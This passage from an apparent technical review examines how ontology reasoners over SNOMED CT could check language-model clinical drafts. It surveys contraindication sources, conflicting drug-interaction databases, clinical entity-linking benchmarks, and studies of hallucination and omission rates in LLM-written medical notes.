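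DeLuca and colleagues also offer a list of some 248,000 contraindications, which they made by extending each entry to every subtype of the disease. They warn users not to treat these as official contraindications. A description logic reasoner draws the same inference automatically. This is useful when the class is *penicillin* but riskier when a label uses a broad term such as "liver disease", because only some of the diagnoses under such a term may pose a real danger with the drug, as Then and colleagues note. The extended list is about 62 times as long as the original, so one careless entry near the top of the hierarchy could produce many false flags.

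A knowledge graph for drug-induced kidney injury comes closer to what a reasoner can use. A knowledge graph is a network of facts, each linking two things by a named relation. *Computer-Interpretable Domain Knowledge for Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Vos, Vagliano and colleagues, 2026) describes how this one was built from a Dutch prescribing reference and the Netherlands' national drug database, using a program to link the Dutch text to SNOMED CT concepts. The graph covers 785 drugs and has 3,535 contraindication links, along with side effects and interactions. It represents drugs and conditions as classes, so a query can follow SNOMED CT's hierarchy. Exact matching found 13 side effects shared by naproxen, furosemide and enalapril. Grouping narrower terms under broader ones, such as vertigo under dizziness, raised the number to 25.

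The hierarchy did not always group terms as the team needed. *Liver impairment*, for example, was not in the same branch as *liver failure*. For kidney disease, the team added its own groups of related concepts, which improved the answers considerably. On 24 test questions written with a medical expert's help, the graph returned 75% of the expected answers to clinical questions and 65% of those to research questions.

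Two medical experts also judged a sample of the links between the Dutch text and SNOMED CT. For contraindications, precision was 0.63 and recall 0.48, with half credit for partly correct links. Recall rose to 0.62 when the team counted only terms that SNOMED CT contains, which implies that about a quarter of the contraindications in the sample had no matching concept. Moving to SNOMED CT would therefore probably recover only part of Schechner and colleagues' 382. These figures are rough because the sample had only 30 contraindication links. Vos and colleagues also found a case in which the program missed a negation, and they do not yet consider the graph suitable for clinical use.

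### The same drug in different countries

Even a perfect encoding of product information would produce different axioms in different countries. For the 158 drugs that Then and colleagues studied, the German documents listed an average of 11.7 contraindications per drug, the British 9.0 and the US 4.6. Sixteen of the US labels listed none, including those for the antipsychotic olanzapine and the epilepsy drug topiramate, while every German document listed at least one.

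Regulators' policies explain part of this. The European Medicines Agency asks manufacturers to include dangers supported by strong theoretical reasons, and to list hypersensitivity for every drug. The US Food and Drug Administration wants manufacturers to list only known hazards, and only where the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. But the British documents followed the European guidelines, so policy doesn't explain why they listed fewer contraindications than the German ones.

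Weisbach and colleagues compared liver-related contraindications in drug information from Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They picked drugs whose German information contained such a contraindication, and found one in 96% of the British documents, 90% of the Swiss and 34% of the US ones. This selection makes the other three countries look more permissive than a neutral sample would. Individual products are better evidence of how the countries differ. For example, a combination of sitagliptin and metformin, used for diabetes, had a liver-related contraindication in Germany and Britain but not in Switzerland or the United States.

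A language model's treatment plan may follow the US label but fail a check based on the German one, so the same plan can count as correct in one evaluation and as an error in another.

### Disagreement between interaction databases

Interaction databases list pairs of drugs that may be harmful together, usually with a severity rating and advice on what to do. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm et al., 2022) checked the medications of 627 German patients against Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar et al., 2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti,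 Maskell et al., 2022) compared the entire contents of the British National Formulary, the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and Micromedex, rather than starting from patients' medications.

| Comparison | Pairs in at least one source | Pairs in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | 1,684 | 318 (18.9%) |
| Shareef and colleagues | 1,143 | 107 (9.4%) |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | 121,351 | 6,970 (5.7%) |

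The databases disagree partly because they cover different drugs. When Kontsioti and colleagues considered only the 690 ingredients in all three sources, the overlap rose from 5.7% to 15.6%, which is still low. Overlap can be even lower for less-studied products. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, only 2 of 120 interacting pairs appeared in all four databases.

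The databases also disagree about how dangerous a drug pair is. Hecker and colleagues found only 55 pairs with the same severity in all three sources. Stockley's classed 37.4% of its pairs as severe, compared with 0.9% for MediQ. Fifteen of the patients took the muscle relaxant baclofen with ibuprofen, a combination that was severe in Stockley's, mild in MediQ and absent from Drugs.com. A hospital that flagged only severe interactions would flag 11 of the 627 patients using MediQ alone, and 221 using the three databases together.

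The anticoagulant study found a similar spread. Of the 107 pairs in all three databases, Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. Shareef and colleagues had to convert the databases' different terms for severity and advice to common scales, which they acknowledge may have distorted the agreement figures. But some conflicts are clear without a common scale. For example, Micromedex advised against combining the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran, whereas Lexicomp and Drugs.com advised no action.

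### Correct reasoners with opposite verdicts

Suppose two hospitals build checkers with the same reasoner, and a language model drafts a plan that includes both atorvastatin and dabigatran. The first hospital encodes Micromedex's advice as a safety axiom:

∃prescribed.∃hasActiveIngredient.Atorvastatin ⊓ ∃prescribed.∃hasActiveIngredient.Dabigatran ⊑ UnsafePlan

The second hospital uses Lexicomp, which gives it no reason to write this axiom. The first hospital's reasoner proves that the plan is unsafe, while the second hospital's reasoner raises no flag. Each correctly derives exactly what follows from its input, so a reasoner is only as authoritative as the source its designers encoded.

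Hecker and colleagues recommend consulting more than one database, which works for a person who can weigh conflicting advice. But when several databases are loaded into one ontology, each warning becomes an axiom, while advice to take no action adds nothing. Nothing can cancel a warning in a monotonic logic, so every disagreement would produce a warning, and nobody would see that the sources had disagreed. In Hecker and colleagues' data, combining the three databases this way gives 336 severe pairs, compared with 264, 133 and 10 for the individual databases. All three rate only 6 pairs as severe.

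It would be better to give each source its own class, such as *UnsafeAccordingToMicromedex*. The alert could then name the source, and the hospital could decide which sources' alerts should interrupt a prescriber.

### Differences in purpose and threshold

Much of this disagreement may come from how databases choose what to include rather than from disputes about facts. Hecker and colleagues point out that MediQ is for medical professionals, while Drugs.com also serves patients, who need to know when to call a doctor but may find a long list of mild interactions confusing. Some databases may accept a single case report as evidence, and others may require more. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial databases may include too much because their owners fear legal action over an omission.

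Even the severity ratings measure different things. "Severe" in the British National Formulary describes the possible harm to the patient, such as a life-threatening event. The top rating in the French Thesaurus, "contraindicated", is an instruction to the prescriber, so the two sources could describe the same effects for a drug combination and still rate it differently.

This is a good reason not to treat the overlap figures as error rates. It also means designers shouldn't map every database's top rating onto the same class. But different purposes can't explain all the disagreements. The 2019 edition of the French Thesaurus gave the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol its lowest severity rating, while the other two databases placed it in or near their highest category. The 2020 edition raised it to "not recommended". The Thesaurus had the same purpose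 in both years, so the earlier rating was probably too low.

Omissions of well-known dangers are also hard to explain by a source's purpose. In *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015) looked for 360 drug pairs that an expert panel had judged to be critical. They searched DrugBank, a research database, and NDF-RT, a terminology from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each contained just under 60% of the pairs, and 88 pairs were in neither. DrugBank's developers had not built it mainly for clinical use, so its gaps partly support the objection. The objection is weaker for NDF-RT, because it labeled its interactions "critical" or "significant" and some medication apps relied on them. NDF-RT stopped providing interaction data in November 2014. A commercial source contained 91% of the pairs.

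Databases tend to agree more on the more dangerous interactions. NDF-RT and DrugBank shared 24 to 30% of their interactions overall, but about 70% of the critical-list interactions they contained. Kontsioti and colleagues likewise found that interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several databases. A checker that focuses on the most serious dangers should therefore depend less on which source its designers chose. Before using it, a hospital could test it on an expert list like the 360-pair one to see which pairs it misses.

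## Experiments on turning clinical text into codes

A safety axiom about penicillins applies to SNOMED CT concepts, but language models and clinicians write prose. If the dental patient's allergy appears only in an old letter, entity linking software has to map both the letter and the draft plan to the correct concepts before a reasoner can connect them. If the mapping is wrong, the reasoner's proof can be valid but not apply to the patient.

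### From a phrase to a coded fact

Suppose a note contains the sentence "Pt denies PCN allergy", in which PCN means penicillin. Software can process it in four steps:

1. Find the span, the stretch of text that names something clinical. Here it is "PCN allergy".
2. Propose candidate concepts by comparing the span with the names and synonyms in SNOMED CT. PCN can also stand for percutaneous nephrostomy, a tube that drains a kidney, so the candidates may include concepts that have nothing to do with allergies.
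3. Choose the concept that best fits the surrounding words, or none if no candidate fits.
4. Record the context: whether the note affirms or denies the finding, when it applied, and whether it concerns the patient or someone else, such as a parent. "Denies" makes this a negated allergy.

*Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025) describes MiADE, a system at University College London Hospitals. A program called MedCAT finds the spans and chooses the concepts. Small neural networks then label each diagnosis as confirmed, negated or suspected, and as present, historic or irrelevant. During training, the team replaced each diagnosis with a placeholder so that the networks had to learn from the surrounding words. Otherwise, the networks might have labelled a disease that doctors often suspect as suspected every time. Fixed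 rules then combine the labels with the concept. For example, a negated *fever* becomes *apyrexia*, the SNOMED CT concept for having no fever.

MedCAT coded "analgesia", which the writer had used to mean pain medication, as a finding that the patient could not feel pain. Jiang-Kells and colleagues also warn that "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected" might produce the concept *lung cancer*. With allergies, the software must also determine whether "penicillin" is a drug the patient takes or one the patient reacts to. MiADE has a label for this, but the team had neither tested nor deployed its allergy and medication component because of problems connecting it to the hospital's record system.

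### The SNOMED CT challenge

SNOMED International sponsored a public competition on the first three steps from December 2023 to March 2024. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) reports that six annotators with clinical backgrounds made 74,808 annotations in 272 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. Competitors trained their systems on 204 of the notes, and the organizers tested the systems on the other 68. The annotations covered findings, procedures and body structures but not drugs, so the task could include a penicillin allergy, which is a finding, but not the amoxicillin in a treatment plan.

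The organizers scored each system by intersection over union. For each concept, this is the number of characters that both the annotators and the system linked to it, divided by the number that either linked to it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a note that mentions "CT head", which is seven characters including the space. If this is the concept's only mention, a system that marks just "CT" scores 2/7, or 0.29. One that marks "CT head revealed" scores 7/16, or 0.44, although it has found the right scan. Inexact boundaries therefore lower the score even when they make no clinical difference.

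The final score averages the scores of all concepts that either the annotators or the system used, and each concept counts equally. Suppose a system correctly links all 100 mentions of hypertension and misses the only mention of a rare tumor. Its score is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, even though it handled 100 of 101 mentions correctly. If it instead links the tumor to a wrong concept that appears nowhere else, that concept adds another zero and the score drops to 0.33. According to *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026), a description of the data set, the predicted concept must match exactly, so a closely related one gets no credit.

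The winning system, which relied on a dictionary, scored 0.420. The runner-up used fine-tuned language encoders and scored 0.419, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median final submission scored 0.257. When Davidson and colleagues weighted concepts by how often they occurred, the winner's score rose to about 0.62, so 0.42 does not mean that the software was right 42% of the time.

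Rare concepts lowered the scores the most. The test notes contained 1,288 concepts that did not appear in the training notes. These made up nearly a third of the test concepts but only 8.4% of the annotations. The best score on them was 0.27, compared with 0.53 on concepts seen in training. Contraindications often involve uncommon conditions, so developers of a safety checker can't dismiss this weakness as an artifact of the averaging.

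The human annotators did not fully agree on the codes either. The average overlap between two annotators was 0.85, ignoring differences in boundaries, and Davidson and colleagues treat this as a ceiling for any system's score. Much of the disagreement was probably harmless. For instance, annotators linked "stable" and similar phrases to five different concepts, including *patient's condition stable* and *symptom not changed*. All three prize-winning systems scored zero on *symptom not changed*.

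Davidson and colleagues concluded that none of the submissions was usable for clinical decision support. They were still optimistic, because a quarter of the concepts had scores above 0.95 in all three winning systems.

### "No penicillin allergy"

The organizers left out negation and timing to keep the task simple, and so does the benchmark that succeeded the competition. In *SNO-PI*, Songsiritat (2026) explains that denied findings and family history link to the plain concept. A system can therefore get full marks by giving "penicillin allergy", "no penicillin allergy" and "mother has a penicillin allergy" the same code.

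A safety checker that ignored negation would both miss errors and raise false alarms. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the draft contains "no penicillin allergy," the checker would find the same concept in both and accept the draft's claim as supported. If a note correctly reports that the patient has no such allergy, the checker would add the allergy to the patient's facts and flag a safe order for amoxicillin.

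*ClinicalBench* (2026) examined 3,943 links to clinical facts in the hospital records of 43 patients and found that 15.7% were not simply "present", for example because the finding was recorded as absent or uncertain. Software that ignores context can therefore describe at most 84.3% of these facts correctly.

Plain negation seems to be the easier part. On 189 physician-labeled mentions, the classifier in *ClinicalBench* detected negation with an F1 score of 0.970. In 11 of its 20 errors, it treated a finding that physicians considered present as merely possible because words such as "likely" appeared nearby. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports, however, that a general-purpose Mistral model recognized negation poorly in German emergency notes, while a smaller model trained for the task did much better. Some denials contain no negative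 word. In Thai notes, for example, "able to lie down" implies that the patient does not get breathless when lying flat.

MiADE's results show that the context step can be weak even after training. Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested this step on 121 diagnoses that the software had already linked correctly. It kept all 96 that it should have kept, but dropped only 2 of the 25 that were negated, suspected or irrelevant. Its precision was 80.7%, compared with 79.3% if it had kept everything. In live use, the hospital restricted MiADE to text under headings such as "Diagnoses", and clinicians must approve each suggestion.

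### Later systems

The benchmark reopened in March 2026 with 20 new hidden notes. By October 18, Songsiritat's system, SNO-PI, led with a score of 0.539. The organizers' reference system, which follows the 2024 winner's approach, scored 0.458 on the same notes. This is a better baseline for SNO-PI than the original score of 0.420, which came from different notes.

An earlier version of SNO-PI scored 0.53 in Songsiritat's own tests, and most of the shortfall came from choosing among candidate concepts. With the same candidates but perfect choices, including when to choose none, it would have scored 0.82. Perfect candidate lists would then have added about 0.06, and perfect spans the remaining 0.12. For concepts missing from the training notes, errors mostly occurred before the system chose among candidates. The right concept was among the ten candidates 97% of the time overall, but only 77%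 of the time for these unseen concepts. The public notes contain examples of only 3% of the concepts a system may have to use.

Some of the measured errors come from the annotators' habits. Songsiritat gives the example of a list of allergies in which only one is annotated. The missing annotations don't mean that the patient tolerates the other drugs. Systems learn such habits from the training notes, so a system could improve its score by skipping allergies that a safety checker needs. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that a system is safe.

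Other studies have used clinicians' judgments or a different kind of text:

- Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, compared commercial software with two rheumatologists. They coded lists of diagnoses from outpatient letters, and a panel of clinicians agreed on the right codes for 102 entries.
- Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, expanded the abbreviations in German notes, translated the notes into English and linked them to SNOMED CT. Three cardiologists then rated 120 of the links.
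- Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, had three health information managers code 2,261 short Korean and English entries, first alone and then with suggestions from a system based on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model.
- Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, tested four language models on Thai outpatient documents, with a search step that supplied the candidate concepts.

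| Study | What counted as right | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del-Pinto and colleagues | same codes as the panel | 62% | 78% |
| Del-Pinto and colleagues | good or acceptable to the panel | 88% | 98% |
| Tang and colleagues | correct according to cardiologists | 74% | not tested |
| Lee, Choi and colleagues | first code correct | 70.1% | 83.7% alone, 86.8% with software |
| Tangchitnob and colleagues | exact concept (F1, best model) | 45% | not tested |

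The outpatient study's 88%, which Del-Pinto and colleagues round to "approximately 90%", was measured under favorable conditions. The diagnoses were already in a list, so the software didn't have to find them in running text, and all the letters came from one rheumatology department. When an entry contained several diagnoses, the software never matched the panel's codes exactly, and the rheumatologists did so only 21% of the time.

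The cardiologists' 74% covers only links that the software made. Tang and colleagues did not measure how many terms it missed, and the cardiologists often disagreed with one another. A program that classified types of heart failure from the resulting codes still did as well as a language model given the notes. But that program combines many codes for each patient, so a few wrong ones may not change its answer, whereas a safety axiom can depend on a single code.

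In Thai documents, linking terms to concepts was much harder than finding the terms. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found terms with an F1 score of 83% when approximate boundaries were enough. Its score fell to 45% when it also had to supply the exact concept, or 55% with credit for nearby concepts in the hierarchy.

#### Near misses

Whether a nearly correct code changes a reasoner's result depends on the axiom. Songsiritat notes that linking a staghorn calculus, a large branching kidney stone, to *renal calculus* scores zero in the benchmark. A safety axiom about kidney stones in general would apply with either code, because the reasoner can infer that a staghorn calculus is a kind of renal calculus. An axiom about staghorn stones alone would not apply to a patient given the broader code. In general, a code that is too broad can cause the reasoner to miss a danger, and one that is too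 specific can add details that nobody recorded.

A code that clinicians approve may therefore still be unsafe for a checker. Del-Pinto and colleagues' panel accepted *tenosynovitis* for an entry that also gave the location and the side of the body. That may be fine for a summary of the patient's problems, but a code for *drug allergy* in place of *allergy to penicillin* would be useless for checking whether the patient can take amoxicillin. Del-Pinto and colleagues also stress that an imperfect code may be good for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

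#### People working with software

Lee, Choi and colleagues' results are the best evidence here for keeping a person involved. With the software's suggestions, the managers' first code was correct more often, and the average time per entry fell from 1.57 to 0.72 minutes, including the software's processing time. But the comparison has weaknesses, because all the managers worked without help first and with help about four months later, and they reported their own times in the first round.

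In the table's figures for this study, an entry also counts as correct if it has at least one correct code, although about half the entries needed several. On a stricter measure, the share of an entry's codes that the mapper or software got right, people alone scored 63.2%, the software 62.0%, and people with the software 67.4%.

Even with help, coding 40 short phrases at 0.72 minutes each would take nearly half an hour, which is slow for checking drafts as they appear. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* describes another tool for Korean hospitals, which put the right concept among its top five suggestions for 92.6% of diagnoses, but 70% of cases still needed manual mapping. This much manual work makes more sense for building a hospital's dictionary of local terms, which software can then reuse for every patient.

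### How errors compound

A contraindication involves at least two facts, such as a drug and a patient's condition. If software links each correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it links both correctly in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. If it must also identify the context of each term, with 90% accuracy, it gets both terms and both contexts right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. At the same 90% rate per link, it would link all the terms in a 20-term draft correctly only about 12% of the time.

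MiADE's overall precision for diagnoses is close to the product of the precision of its steps. Before it considered context, 83.2% of the concepts it found were right, and the context step had a precision of 80.7%. Multiplying these gives 67%, and Jiang-Kells and colleagues measured 64.8% for the whole pipeline. Recall fell from 85.2% to 75.2%. The test used only 50 discharge summaries, so these figures could be off by several percentage points.

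Steps before linking add their own errors. Tang and colleagues' software expanded abbreviations with 96.1% accuracy on one English data set but only 64.5% on another, where many abbreviations were rare in the team's example texts.

#### Errors that occur together

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A hurried note full of local shorthand makes both the drug and the condition harder to identify. A mistake in one step also causes mistakes in the next. In the Thai study, models sometimes marked "Amlodipine 5mg" as the term when the reference was just "Amlodipine", which led to the wrong concept.

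If two links are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases. That figure would be 80% if the errors never coincided and 90% if they always did, so dependence changes the result only slightly. If errors tend to occur together, 81% is a little too low.

Dependence between systems' errors is much more harmful when designers use one system to catch another's mistakes. Two linkers that each miss 10% of allergies will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same allergies. Results from the SNOMED CT challenge suggest that real systems' errors partly overlap. The three winning systems used very different methods but did poorly on similar concepts, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 between their scores. When Davidson and colleagues combined the three by voting, the score rose only from 0.420 to 0.442.

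Using the same software on the record and the draft creates a related problem. In the outpatient study, an entry about a heart attack described a stented artery as "RAD", which the software interpreted as reactive airway disease. If a language model copied that abbreviation into a draft summary, the software would probably misread it there too. The checker would then find a lung condition in the summary and support for it in the record, although neither text mentions one.

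People can also make the same mistakes as each other. Lee, Choi and colleagues warn that the experts who set the correct answers worked at the same institution as the people they were testing and followed the same guidance. Any mistakes the two groups shared would count as correct, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

### Codes directly from a language model

A language model could write SNOMED CT codes itself, without separate linking software. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. When the models had no search tool, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the edition of SNOMED CT that the team used. Abbreviations for blood tests caused many of these errors, and GPT-5.2 sometimes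 gave codes from LOINC, a different terminology for tests and measurements.

Software can catch nearly all such codes. The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit calculated from the others, and most of the invented codes had the wrong one. Looking up each code in the current edition catches the rest, as well as withdrawn concepts, which made up about 4 to 5% of the distinct codes.

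Real codes with the wrong meaning are a bigger problem than nonexistent ones, because they pass these tests. When Born and colleagues gave the models the exact phrases to code, only 35 to 52% of the real codes matched the reference. These figures probably understate the models' accuracy. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival system, and they used its software to add annotations to the test data, so a reasonable alternative code could count as an error. This doesn't affect the figures for nonexistent codes.

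Letting the models choose from search results almost eliminated nonexistent codes, but the models then matched only about a quarter of the reference annotations. Born and colleagues offered five candidates per term and did not try to optimize the search, so a better search tool might raise that share considerably. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models that chose primary care codes from search results. Most produced almost no invented codes, but the models tended to pick a code even when none fitted, in one case for an unintelligible entry.

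Testing whether codes exist also cannot detect omissions. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* had models list the codes needed for studies of drug effects. Of 364 errors, 268 were missing codes and only 5 were malformed or nonexistent codes. The mix of errors depends on the task. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, nonexistent codes and real codes used wrongly were about equally common.

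Structured fields are another option. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills in a fixed FHIR template and a validator returns faulty records for repair. In 20 notes that a person checked, 42 errors remained:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| missed term | 17 |
| code at the wrong level of detail | 12 |
| wrong relation between items | 8 |
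| broken template rule | 3 |
| invented term | 2 |

Only three of these errors broke the template's rules. A template, like an integrity constraint, can't check whether an allergy entry lists the right substance.

A model that drafts a plan could fill in such fields alongside the text, so the checker would not have to interpret the text. But the checker would then test the fields while the clinician read the text, and the two might differ. For example, the fields could contain azithromycin while the text recommended amoxicillin. It would be safer to generate the text from the fields after the check, or to check the order the clinician enters. Prescribing software normally takes the drug from a coded list, so the order needs no entity linking, but an allergy mentioned only in an old letter still does.

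## Studies of errors in clinical language model output

How much a reasoner could help depends on which mistakes language models make. Most studies of these mistakes use the word *hallucination* for any statement that the source doesn't support, whether or not the source contradicts it. They count missing information separately, as omissions.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these counts in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which gave 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

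The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%). They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also marked 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant information missing from the notes, and rated 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major.

The 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the 3.45% omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, so the two can't be compared directly. Notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions were about nine times as common.

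Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four types:

- 82 fabrications, where the note contained something that nobody had said
- 56 negations, where the note denied a clinically relevant fact
- 33 contextual errors, where the note mixed up separate topics
- 20 causality errors, where the note gave a cause that the conversation didn't support

The negations look like the best targets for a reasoner because they contradict a fact. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most concerning type, since a later reader who sees two conflicting statements may not know which is true.

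The overall rate averages results from good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, compared with 9 in an experiment without the extraction step. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. Checkers usually begin by extracting claims, so they may introduce similar errors, although extraction may be easier from a finished note, which is shorter and tidier than a conversation.

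In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has a note-writing product. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

### Hospital summaries and commercial scribes

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to write discharge summaries from the doctors' notes for 100 emergency department visits in San Francisco. Reviewers compared each summary with the original note. They called an error an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct information, and a hallucination if it didn't.

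| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| omission | 47% | 50% |

Inaccuracies here roughly correspond to contradictions, and hallucinations to unsupported claims. The reviewers' comments on GPT-4 list 10 inaccuracies and 48 hallucinations, so a check for contradictions alone could have found few of these errors.

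Some of the 48 hallucinations would not occur in normal use, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled in a missing detail, for example with the word "headache". Another 24 hallucinations concerned follow-up, such as an appointment that nobody had arranged or advice on when to return to the hospital. The advice was often appropriate, but the doctor's note didn't contain it.

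An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.57. The highest rating, a 6, went to a summary in which GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", although the patient had a migraine.

Much of the difference between hallucination rates of 42% and 1.47% comes from the unit counted. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study had about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The true share was probably lower, since the errors were concentrated in certain experiments. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which are hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted.

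Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. They do not name the products or the models behind them. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the team ran each scribe on the same eight recordings of actors playing doctor and patient. Every scribe made errors. The median number of errors was 0 for a consultation about headaches, where the doctor was clear about the diagnosis and plan, and 5 for one about a rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain.

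Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the errors rated this severe.

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, found a very different mix of errors at a hospital in Kyoto. The hospital uses a commercial service from Ubie, which doesn't disclose the underlying model. The researchers checked 11 drafts against the patients' records and found 19 hallucinations and one omission. Twelve of the hallucinations were contextual, six were fabrications, one was a causality error, and none were negations. The researchers rated 10 of the 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the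 six fabrications. A therapist would still correct the drafts before use.

The contextual errors were typically old information presented as current, such as an earlier assessment score. A long hospital stay produces many old values, whereas a transcript covers a single conversation. This may explain why contextual errors dominated in Kyoto but made up only 17% of the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' study. If negation errors had been as common in Kyoto as in that study, Nakano and Imura would have found five or six. The sample is small, but the type of document probably affects which errors occur.

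| Study | Model | Documents | False or unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 450 consultation notes | 191 | 1,712 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 emergency summaries | 58 | 64 |
| Draper and colleagues | undisclosed | 56 consultation notes | 16% of errors | 84% of errors |
| Nakano and Imura | undisclosed | 11 rehabilitation summaries | 19 | 1 |

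The single omission found in Kyoto may reflect the method more than the software's performance. Nakano and Imura say they compared each statement in the draft with the record, which works well for finding false statements but poorly for finding omissions. They had also helped build the system they were rating.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

A tool that recommends treatment can make errors about medicine as well as about the patient. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that six language models recommending emergency treatment for strokes had mean rates of 33.6% for hallucinations and 38.5% for omissions. Combining several model-based agents lowered these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%. This was a development study, and there is better evidence from Kenya on how clinicians respond to such mistakes.

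Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024 the company added a button to its record system that sent the details of a visit to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for this advice.

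The physicians found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%). In 14 of these, GPT-4o misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation, for example taking "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". The researchers classified eight others as contradicting the clinician's notes, but in their example, the response stated that there were no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration. A reasoner would treat that statement as unknown rather than contradicted. Another eight misinterpreted a measurement, and for the remaining 20 the reviewers didn't explain the problem well enough to classify it.

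Harmful advice was more common than hallucinations. The physicians judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern. Some had more than one problem:

| Problem | Responses |
|---|---|
| inappropriate medication | 54 |
| failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis | 37 |
| wrong diagnosis | 17 |
| incorrect or unsafe dose | 6 |
| inappropriate test | 3 |
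| advice unsuited to the local context | 3 |
| other | 24 |

Harmful recommendations reached the final documentation in 67 of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 362 visits, clinicians kept their own potentially harmful plan even though GPT-4o had given helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

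That conclusion may be too strong. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major concerns again, many turned out to be judgement calls. In most, GPT-4o had not flagged a problem, such as an incorrect treatment, in what the clinician had already written. If the clinician then left the treatment in place, it would appear in the final documentation whether or not anyone had read the advice. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the recommendations.

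Before anyone consulted GPT-4o, 547 of the clinicians' 1,469 records (37%) raised a safety concern, and about half of these concerns involved inappropriate medication. A checker could therefore find more to correct in clinicians' notes than in the model's output, at least in these clinics.

#### The randomized trial

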